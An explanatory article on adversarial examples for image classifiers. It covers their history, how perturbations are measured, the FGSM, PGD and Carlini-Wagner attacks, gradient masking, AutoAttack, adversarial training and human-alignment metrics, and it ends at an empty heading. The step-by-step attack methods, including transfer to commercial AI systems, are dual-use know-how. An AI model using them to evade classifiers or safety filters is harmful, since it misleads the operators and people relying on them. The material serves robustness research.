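# Adversarial examples as a measure of robustness, and whether attacks change what people see

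## What is an adversarial example, and how was the problem discovered?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-known cases are photographs. A model that correctly labels a picture of an elephant may label it a clock after an attacker makes pixel changes that a casual viewer would take for a slight imaging fault. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel. Researchers have studied the effect in spam filters and other simpler classifiers since about 2004, and in deep neural networks since 2013. Some study it because attackers can exploit it, and others because it seems to show that models recognise objects in a different way from people. Whether it does show that depends on facts about people as well as models.

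### Classifiers, gradients and attacks

An image classifier takes a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and returns a score for each class. The scores are usually scaled to add up to 1 so that they can serve as probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. Much of the research uses two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes in its standard version. Models often take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

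Most of the models are convolutional neural networks (CNNs) or vision transformers. A CNN applies small filters across the whole image and combines their outputs into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another through a mechanism called attention.

Attacks on either family usually rely on a gradient. During training, software calculates how much the model's error would change if each internal weight increased slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and runs the same calculation for the pixels. This gives a number for every pixel value, showing how much the score for "cat", for example, would rise if that value increased slightly. Raising the values where this number is positive and lowering them where it is negative makes the image score higher as a cat. The attacker takes a small step,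 recalculates the gradient for the new image and steps again, trimming the total change whenever it passes a set limit. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of this kind.

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong answer in advance and raises its score. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, so the attacker only needs to lower the correct answer's score. The difference matters on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, and an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman. Athalye and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks on ImageNet models, with randomly chosen target classes, which is harder.

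Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. With white-box access, they have its architecture and weights and can compute its gradient directly. With black-box access, they can at most submit images and see the model's answers. Black-box attackers commonly train or download a substitute model, attack it, and submit the resulting images to the real target. This often works because a perturbation made with one model frequently affects another, which is called transfer. The term also covers the effect of a model-made perturbation on a person.

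### From spam filters to handwritten digits

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could get past spam filters. The filters of the time were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer could misspell the words that most strongly suggested spam and insert words typical of legitimate mail. By starting with the words of greatest weight, the spammer could change as few words as possible and keep the message readable. From 2005, spammers also put their text inside images, and when filters began extracting that text, spammers added noise to the images.

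Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 two researchers reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli point out that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for the one tested, so its failure did not show that the classifier was secure.

The remedy was to follow the classifier's gradient. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) did this against neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Their practical test again used malicious PDF files, which the classifier judged by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost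 always enough to get past a linear classifier. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute classifier on 100 files. The neural networks at first looked much more resistant, but only because their gradient was close to zero in many places, so the attack could not get started. Adding a term to the attack that drew the altered file towards typical legitimate files solved this.

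In a small demonstration in the same paper, the attack altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. When the attack followed only the classifier's gradient, the altered digit only weakly resembled a 7, yet the classifier reliably labelled it as one. When Biggio and colleagues added the term that favours resemblance to real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. That version took a less direct route and lowered the classifier's score more slowly.

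### The discovery in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). By Biggio and Roli's account, they were trying to understand what deep networks had learned, not working on security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's classification. They expected changes to the background or to the object's structure and appearance that a person could make sense of, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

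Given an image and a chosen wrong label, an optimisation procedure searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network give that label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so the procedure approximated it. It succeeded on every image the researchers tried. For AlexNet, the CNN that had set the standard on ImageNet the year before, they showed randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly before perturbation and labelled as ostriches afterwards. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

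Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations roughly one-sixteenth that size, chosen by the search, reduced accuracy to zero.

The researchers were most surprised that perturbations made for one network also caused errors in others. To test whether the perturbations merely exploited accidents of one network's training, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made with a network from one half raised the error of a network from the other to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% under random noise of similar size. When they scaled the perturbations up by more than 50%, the error rose to 43%, while noise of the new size produced 2.7%. The two networks therefore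 shared a weakness that neither could have picked up from the other's images, although perturbations of the minimum size exposed only a little of it.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the space of possible images, scattered so densely that one is always close by. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products, and an attacker may change each value by at most a small amount ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, and n is the number of pixel values. The effect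 on the score therefore grows with n, even though ε stays the same. If ε is 1/255 of the brightness range and n is 150,528, the score changes as much as it would if about 590 values of average weight went from fully dark to fully bright. Random noise has little effect because its changes to the score mostly cancel out.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. If so, changing an image by a single step along the sign of the gradient should be enough to fool them. When they tested this, one network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits, with high confidence. They also argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that misleads one will tend to mislead another. In one comparison, when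 a simple linear classifier and a deep network both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their account explains every shared mistake.

A one-step attack took little enough computation to use during training. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" made new adversarial examples at each training step and trained the network on them with the correct labels, a procedure now called adversarial training. The error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% or more.

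### Defences and broken defences

Researchers then proposed many defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, sort most of them into three kinds: training on adversarial examples, adding a second model that detects and rejects them, and cleaning the image before the classifier receives it. They count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence stopped counting as a research contribution long ago, and papers that reported breaks tended to cover eight, nine, ten or thirteen defences at a time.

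Athalye and colleagues explained why so many defences had looked sound. They examined nine from one leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient that attacks use. For example, a defence might pass the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative, so that a gradient attack fails and the evaluators report a robust model. The weakness is still there, as it was in the networks that at first resisted the PDF attack. The cleaning step barely changes the image, so an attacker can run it as normal and ignore it when calculating the gradient. Using this and similar methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. A stronger form of adversarial training, which uses many-step attacks, held up better, but a model trained this way classified only 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

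The problem remains open. *Position* (2025), an essay on the state of the field, calls progress slow even on the "toy" problem of small perturbations and attributes this partly to evaluations that lacked rigour. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but none under a standard set of attacks, so high accuracy evidently does not ensure resistance to attack. Commercial systems are also vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available models and techniques about a decade old to make perturbations that transferred to the leading commercial AI systems of that spring.

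### The assumption about people

An adversarial example, as originally conceived, changes a model's answer without changing a person's. An experimenter can check the model's answer by running the model, but the early papers on deep networks reported no experiment on whether people's answers stayed the same. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object an image shows, and Goodfellow and colleagues stated in a footnote that people can read their perturbed digits without difficulty. Both statements are plausible to anyone who looks at the pictures.

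Later definitions replaced human judgement with a limit on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues defined an adversarial example as an image that is within a small distance of the original and that the model misclassifies, and they assumed that images this close look the same. Earlier work on spam and malware had also used limits, but those represented what the attacker needed to preserve, which was the meaning of the message or the function of the PDF. A limit on pixel changes is a looser substitute for human judgement because it doesn't account for which pixels change or what the changes depict.

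"People are unaffected" is also ambiguous. It may mean that viewers cannot see the perturbation, that they see it but still name the object correctly, or that it has no influence on them at all. The last claim is much stronger than the others and does not follow from them. A viewer might correctly identify an elephant every time and still find one altered version of the image slightly more clock-like than another. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the fascination with these images rests on an assumption that people are immune. Experiments, including their own, have since given reasons to doubt that assumption.

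*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, cites the "astonishingly large" gap in robustness between people and machines as a sign that the two make decisions in fundamentally different ways. That inference requires evidence about people as well as models, and about what the perturbation changed. An attack can succeed by altering the shape of an animal's head or by adding a faint pattern that means nothing to anyone, and a count of successful attacks does not distinguish between them. Two altered 3s from 2013 had already shown this problem, since the classifier called both of them a 7 but only one looked much like a 7. This leaves open what a successful attack can show about how a model recognises objects.

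## How is robustness measured by the size of the smallest successful attack?

Researchers usually measure robustness by how large a perturbation a model can withstand. Some search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer to each image, then average the sizes. Others set a maximum size in advance and count the images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation up to that size. Both methods need a definition of size, and both can overestimate robustness if the attack misses perturbations that would change the model's answer.

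### The size of a perturbation

Write the perturbation δ as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value, on a scale where 0 is fully dark and 1 is fully bright. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

This is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to n. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

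Suppose an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can store. The perturbation's L-infinity norm is 1/255, and its L2 norm is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. Another attacker changes only three pixels, moving each of their nine values by half the brightness range. The L2 norm is again 1.5, but the L-infinity norm is now 0.5. A limit on the L2 norm therefore allows large changes in a few places, while a limit on the L-infinity norm allows small changes to every value but no large ones. Neither norm depends on where in the image the changes fall.

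The same image can illustrate Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument. If each of the 150,528 values has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker matches the sign of each 1/255 change to the sign of the weight, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs of the changes were random, the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller, even though the perturbation would be the same size by either norm.

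For a linear model, the size of the smallest successful perturbation can be calculated from the weights. To raise the score by an amount g, the attacker needs an L-infinity norm of at least g divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, or an L2 norm of at least g divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For the earlier model, a shift of 5.9 requires an L-infinity norm of 1/255 or an L2 norm of 1.5. A second model might give weights of ±0.1 to 1,505 of the values and ignore the rest. The same shift would still require an L2 norm of 1.5, but the smallest L-infinity norm would be 10/255, so the second model would be ten times as robust by the L-infinity norm and equally robust by the L2 norm.

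Image size also affects these measurements. A 336-by-336 image has 338,688 values, so changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 2.3. That is 1.5 times the figure at 224 by 224, even though each value changes by the same amount. L2 figures for models with different input sizes are not directly comparable without a correction, such as dividing by the square root of the number of values. The L-infinity norm does not grow with image size, but the attacker has 2.25 times as many values to work with in the larger image. This matters in practice because the most accurate of the 283 models surveyed in *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) takes 336-pixel images, while many of the others take smaller ones.

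### Perturbation tolerance and robust accuracy

For each test image, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. A model's perturbation tolerance is the average of r over the images, estimated from the smallest perturbations an attack can find. Its robust accuracy at size ε is the share of images that it classifies correctly when unperturbed and for which r is greater than ε. The values of r therefore determine the robust accuracy at every size, which forms a curve that starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) plots these curves. Most other work reports a single point on the curve.

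The average size of the smallest successful perturbation and robust accuracy at a fixed size can rank models differently. Suppose that, for five test images, the smallest successful perturbations have sizes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 8 on model A, and all have size 1.5 on model B. Model A has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But if the attacker can use perturbations only up to size 1, model A still classifies one of the five images correctly, while model B classifies all five correctly. The average can be high even when most images are easy to attack, and robust accuracy at one size doesn't show how robust the model is at other sizes.

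By convention, the limit for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255 or an L2 norm of 0.5, and the limit for ImageNet is an L-infinity norm of 4/255. These conditions aren't equally hard. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models and calls the L2 condition the weaker threat. Robust models averaged 76% accuracy under the L2 condition and 53% under the L-infinity condition, though the two groups contain different models.

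Images that a model gets wrong without any attack also lower its robust accuracy. To separate these errors from the ones that attacks cause, *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacked only the images that every model in a group classified correctly.

### How the attacks search

The fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM, is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Its formula is

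δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's probability for the correct class falls, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Every value moves by the full amount that the L-infinity limit allows.

For a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the limit does more damage than this one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a classifier of this kind that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the classifier's error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on attacked ones. A person looking at the added pattern would see no obvious connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so it is reliable only close to the starting image, and one large step may go in a poor direction.

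Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. For an L-infinity limit, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Trim any value whose total change now exceeds ε, and return to step 2.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If a step would take the change in a value from 7/255 to 9/255, the attacker trims it to 8/255. This trimming is the "projection" in the name. In the L2 version, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation if its L2 norm exceeds the limit. Pixels with larger gradients therefore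 change more. Linsley and colleagues chose this version because they wanted to compare the pattern of changes with maps of what people look at, and FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

FGSM and PGD both need a size limit to start with. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016 searches for a small perturbation directly. In its L2 version, the attacker minimises

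‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

The first term penalises large perturbations. The second penalises failure through f, the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the attacker's chosen class. It falls to zero once the chosen class is ahead. If an image's top score is 12, for "elephant", and it scores 7 for the attacker's chosen class, "clock", f starts at 5. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search returns a tiny perturbation that doesn't work, and if c is too large, it returns one that works but is bigger than necessary. The attacker therefore repeats the search with different values of c, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

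The attack uses the model's raw scores rather than the probabilities computed from them. A very confident model may give the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes, but the raw scores still give a useful direction for changing the image. A change of variable keeps every pixel within its legal range. Other attacks have used the same score comparison, and Bartoldson and colleagues used it as the loss in a 40-step PGD.

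An attacker can also search for the smallest successful perturbation by repeating PGD at different size limits. Linsley and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 10. A binary search tries the middle of the range first. If the attack succeeds there, the search continues in the lower half, and if it fails, in the upper half. Ten halvings narrow the range from 10 to about 0.01. The method assumes that an attack that fails at one limit would also fail at every smaller one. This is true of a perfect attack, since a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A real attack may fail at one limit but succeed at a smaller one, and the search then overestimates the smallest successful size.

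### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack shows that r is at most the size of its perturbation, but no attack can establish a lower bound on r, because a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Salvatore and colleagues point out that robust accuracy measured with any set of attacks is likewise only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images.

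The effort put into an attack affects how loose the bound is. Linsley and colleagues used three PGD steps per attack, which let them test each model on 1,000 images in 30 minutes to four hours. Every attack succeeded, but three steps leave little chance to correct a poor direction, so the perturbations they found may be larger than necessary. The excess may differ between models, because some have gradients that are harder to follow, and this difference could change how the models rank.

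In the extreme case, the gradient gives the attack no useful direction, and a weak model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues found this problem, called gradient masking, in most of the defences they examined in 2018. They also listed checks for it. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step one, and an attacker without access to the model should not do better than one with full access. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Results that break these rules indicate that the attack is failing for reasons other than the model's robustness.

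A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the limit can change the answer. One small network in the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and nearly all the other models in the table have only the measured figure.

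### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the risk that one badly tuned attack will flatter a model. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them:

- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls, so that nobody has to choose a step size.
- A targeted Auto-PGD, which tries specific wrong classes and uses a loss based on differences between raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not weaken it.
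- FAB, which looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes.
- Square, which changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the model's output, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

A model can seem much more robust when tested with one attack than with four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for each attack separately on face-recognition models with various privacy defences. One defended model kept 88.8% accuracy against Square, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have judged it highly robust. Its accuracy was 16.9% against FAB, 0.9% against each of the two versions of Auto-PGD, and 0% against all four attacks together.

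For models that really are robust, the difference is smaller. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet models tested on the same 1,000 images. A ResNet-101, a common type of CNN, classified 46.5% correctly under a 100-step PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. For the other three models, PGD overstated robust accuracy by 1.6 to 2.5 points.

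RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The organisers set up RobustBench because thousands of papers had left it unclear which defences worked. They accept only certain kinds of model, because a fixed set of attacks cannot reliably measure the robustness of every possible defence. They also invite researchers to submit stronger attacks designed for a particular model, and record the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

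These extra attacks have lowered some results considerably. One entry added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust model. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, nearly five points more than that model. When evaluators applied perturbations made with the original model, the entry's score dropped to 64.20%, more than two points below the original model's score. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators ran Square 30 times from different starting points.

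AutoAttack is also slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues needed 5.4 hours to run it on 1,000 images for one large ImageNet model. They propose a quicker test that uses no attack and instead compares where an image has edges with where the model's gradient has them. Across several groups of models, its rankings agreed with attack-based ones for about 84% of pairs. That may be good enough to choose which models to test with attacks, and Wang and colleagues present the test as a first stage of evaluation. It cannot replace attacks, since nobody has yet shown in general why the two should agree. Wang and colleagues do not treat PGD or AutoAttack as ground truth either.

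### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The most robust models on these tests all come from adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with the version that became standard, which uses PGD and treats training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

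Here f_θ is the model with weights θ. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the limit that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the attack produced. PGD has to run again at every training step because the old perturbations no longer suit the updated model.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training has the same weakness as testing. Training can lower the loss by making the model robust or by making it hard to attack with the particular method in use. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the largest of three models did worse than the middle one against Auto-PGD until the researchers trained it with two attack steps instead of one. *Auto-ART* reports that gradient masking can appear under some settings even in TRADES, a widely used form of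 adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

With the usual ten PGD steps, each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Robust models also benefit from far more data than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make 300 million more. Their best model reached 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

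That 2024 result was still the best CIFAR-10 figure on RobustBench in April 2026. A modified version of that model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel's comparison lists it as the most robust. A stronger attack has since lowered its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. A perfect score may be impossible, because Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also get about a tenth of the attacked images wrong.

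On ImageNet, the highest AutoAttack score that Bunzel found on the leaderboard was 62.12%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report 71.0%, apparently the highest published figure, for a vision transformer with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion web images. To reduce the computation needed, they first trained it on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger attacks. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about twenty times as much computation. The 71.0% figure can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 record, because the ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows each pixel to change only half as much.

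Robustness to one kind of perturbation only partly carries over to others. The billion-parameter model, which was trained only against L-infinity attacks, classified 70.4% of images correctly under attacks with an L2 norm of up to 2. Its accuracy was 46.7% under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, which permits very large changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* describes a wider test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case performance was below random guessing.

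Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reports that the same three networks reached between 80% and 83% on ImageNet when trained without attacks, about ten points more than with adversarial training. Bunzel compared robust models with standard models of the same or similar design and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half of the pairs matched only approximately in design, but all the ImageNet pairs matched exactly.

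Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. On handwritten digits, it slightly lowered the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84%. On ImageNet, robust models are still less accurate than standard ones on clean images, but the gap has shrunk. The robust models that Bunzel lists from 2019 averaged 63% accuracy on clean images, and those from 2024 averaged 77%. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter model reached 83.9%, while the best standard model in Bunzel's comparison scored 91.0%.

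## How can one tell whether an attack changes features that people use?

A minimal-perturbation attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer. An attack is perceptually aligned if its perturbation changes features that people use to recognise the object, such as an animal's eyes or a car's wheels. Whether a minimal-perturbation attack is aligned depends mostly on the model, because the search follows the model's gradient. If a model recognises monkeys by their faces, the smallest perturbation that misleads it will probably alter the face, making the attack perceptually aligned. The perturbation will probably alter the surrounding leaves instead if the model uses those to recognise monkeys.

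### Size and location together

A perturbation may be small or large, and it may or may not change the features people use. The four combinations have different implications for security and for how closely the model resembles human vision.

| Perturbation needed | Security | Similarity to human vision |
|---|---|---|
| Small, away from the features people use | An attacker can change the answer without anyone noticing. | The model depends on details that people ignore or cannot see. |
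| Small, on the features people use | The attack is still hard to notice. | The model depends on the same parts of the object as people do, but reacts to differences there that people overlook. |
| Large, away from the features people use | Viewers may see the change but take it for a poor-quality image, since the object is intact. | The model withstands more change but still depends on different parts of the image. |
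| Large, on the features people use | Viewers will probably notice, and may struggle to recognise the object themselves. | The model depends on the same parts as people do, and only a substantial change there misleads it. |

"Large" here refers to the norm, which is an imperfect guide to what people notice. Linsley and colleagues mention the extreme case of changing a single pixel at the edge of the image. Turning that pixel from black to white gives an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.7, which is larger than the norm from changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by 1/255.

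Existing defences can force an attacker to use a larger perturbation, but they don't control where it falls. Linsley and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, under which only large perturbations of diagnostic features should fool a robust model. Diagnostic features are those that people rely on to recognise the object. A successful attack on such a model would also affect people, which would make it easier to detect and less useful to the attacker.

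If an attack has to change what people see, how much security this provides depends on who looks at the image. A seller who alters a photograph of a banned product to get it past an automated filter gains nothing if customers can no longer recognise the product. But a self-driving car may misread an altered road sign whether or not people can still read it, and visible damage helps only if someone notices it in time.

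The proposal also combines two possible effects on people. An attack might make the object harder to recognise, or it might lead people to the same wrong answer as the model. Distorting a monkey's face could easily make the monkey harder to recognise without leading people to the model's answer. An experimenter would have to show people the attacked images to test either effect. Linsley and colleagues instead compared the location of each attack with a map of the features that people had marked as important in the original image.

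### How players made the ClickMe maps

The maps came from an online game called ClickMe. In its forerunner, which Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) describe in *Clicktionary*, one person revealed parts of a picture and another tried to recognise the object from them as quickly as possible. Pairing players was difficult, so the game produced maps for only a few hundred images.

*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) describes ClickMe, which replaced the second player with a CNN. The player saw an ImageNet photograph with its category name above it and used the mouse to paint over the most informative parts. After the first click, moving the cursor painted patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The CNN received only the painted parts, with each patch enlarged to 21 by 21 pixels to keep the game fast. The round ended when the correct category appeared among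 the CNN's five best guesses, or after seven seconds. Players earned more points for finishing sooner, and high scorers won prizes. Time ran out in 47% of rounds, but the researchers also kept the maps painted in those rounds.

The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, about 2.4 maps per image. Combining an image's maps gives each location a value that reflects how often players painted it. Players nearly always concentrated on the face of an animal, even for snakes. They favoured the front of vehicles and parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

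Because players earned points by helping a CNN, they might have learned to paint the features that helped the CNN instead of the ones people use. To check this, the researchers compared ClickMe maps with Clicktionary maps, which came from games between two people, and found a strong correlation.

They also tested whether people could recognise objects from the marked features alone. 120 people saw briefly flashed images and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. Scrambled patterns hid all but a chosen share of each image's most important pixels. ClickMe maps determined which pixels were important for half the participants, and maps of what draws people's attention when they look at a picture without a task did so for the other half. Participants in the ClickMe group reached their best performance once 40% of the marked features were visible, or 6% of the image. Those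 in the attention-map group reached theirs only when they saw the whole image.

This is good evidence that the marked features are enough to tell animals from other things, but weaker evidence about the finer distinctions in ImageNet, where telling two breeds of dog apart may require looking at the coat or the ears.

The maps also vary from one group of players to another. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, repeatedly split the players in half and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the two halves' maps. The paper also describes the maps as approximate and not precise to the pixel.

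### Calculating adversarial alignment

Adversarial alignment is the Spearman rank correlation between an image's ClickMe map and its perturbation, averaged over images. This correlation compares only the order of the values, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Linsley and colleagues used one image from each ImageNet class and the smallest successful perturbation that their L2 attack found for it.

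Suppose an image of a monkey is divided into six patches. The table ranks the patches by how important they are to people and by how much each of two attacks changes them, with 6 as the highest rank.

| Patch | Importance to people | Change under attack A | Change under attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Muzzle | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Ears | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Body | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Branch | 2 | 3 | 6 |
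| Sky | 1 | 1 | 5 |

When no patches tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of patches and d is the difference between a patch's two ranks. For attack A, the differences are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 and 0, and their squares add up to 4. The score is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. For attack B, the squares add up to 66, so the score is 1 − 396/210, or −0.89. Attack A mainly changes the face, and attack B mainly changes the background.

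Doubling every change doesn't alter the ranks, so the score stays the same. Using ranks separates where an attack changes the image from how much it changes it, but it also hides how concentrated the attack is. An attack that changes the six patches by 100, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units gets the same score as one that changes them by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the first concentrates most of its effect on one patch and the second spreads it across the image.

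For a real image, the calculation requires two further choices. A perturbation has three colour values at each pixel, each of which can be positive (brighter) or negative (darker), while a ClickMe map has only one value per pixel. Linsley and colleagues do not say in their paper whether they dropped the signs before ranking or how they combined the three colour values.

The score can depend heavily on whether it counts the sign of each change. Suppose an attack changes the six patches by −6, +5, −4, +3, −2 and +1. Without the signs, the order matches people's exactly and the score is 1. With them, the eyes rank last because they darkened the most, and the score is −0.26. Linsley and colleagues take a negative score to mean that the attack mainly affects the background, which makes sense only if the score ignores the signs.

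The ranking of pixels can also depend on how the changes in their three colour values are combined. If one pixel's values change by 3, 0 and 0 and another's by 2, 2 and 0, the first ranks higher by largest change and the second by total change.

Even a perfectly aligned attack may score well below 1, because players leave most of an image unpainted and those pixels all tie for last place. In the flashed-image experiment, 6% of the pixels made up 40% of the marked features, so the marked features covered about 15% of an image. If the other 85% tie, a perturbation without ties can score at most about 0.62. Smoothing the maps would break many ties and raise this maximum.

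Objects also tend to be near the centre of ImageNet photographs, so a perturbation concentrated there may get a positive score whatever it depicts. Fel and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared ClickMe maps with the gradients of 84 networks. As a control, they used the average ClickMe map, which is brightest near the centre, to predict the map for each image. Only 42 of the networks did better. Scores for attacks need the same control before a modest positive value can count as evidence that a model uses the same features as people.

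### What the location of a perturbation leaves out

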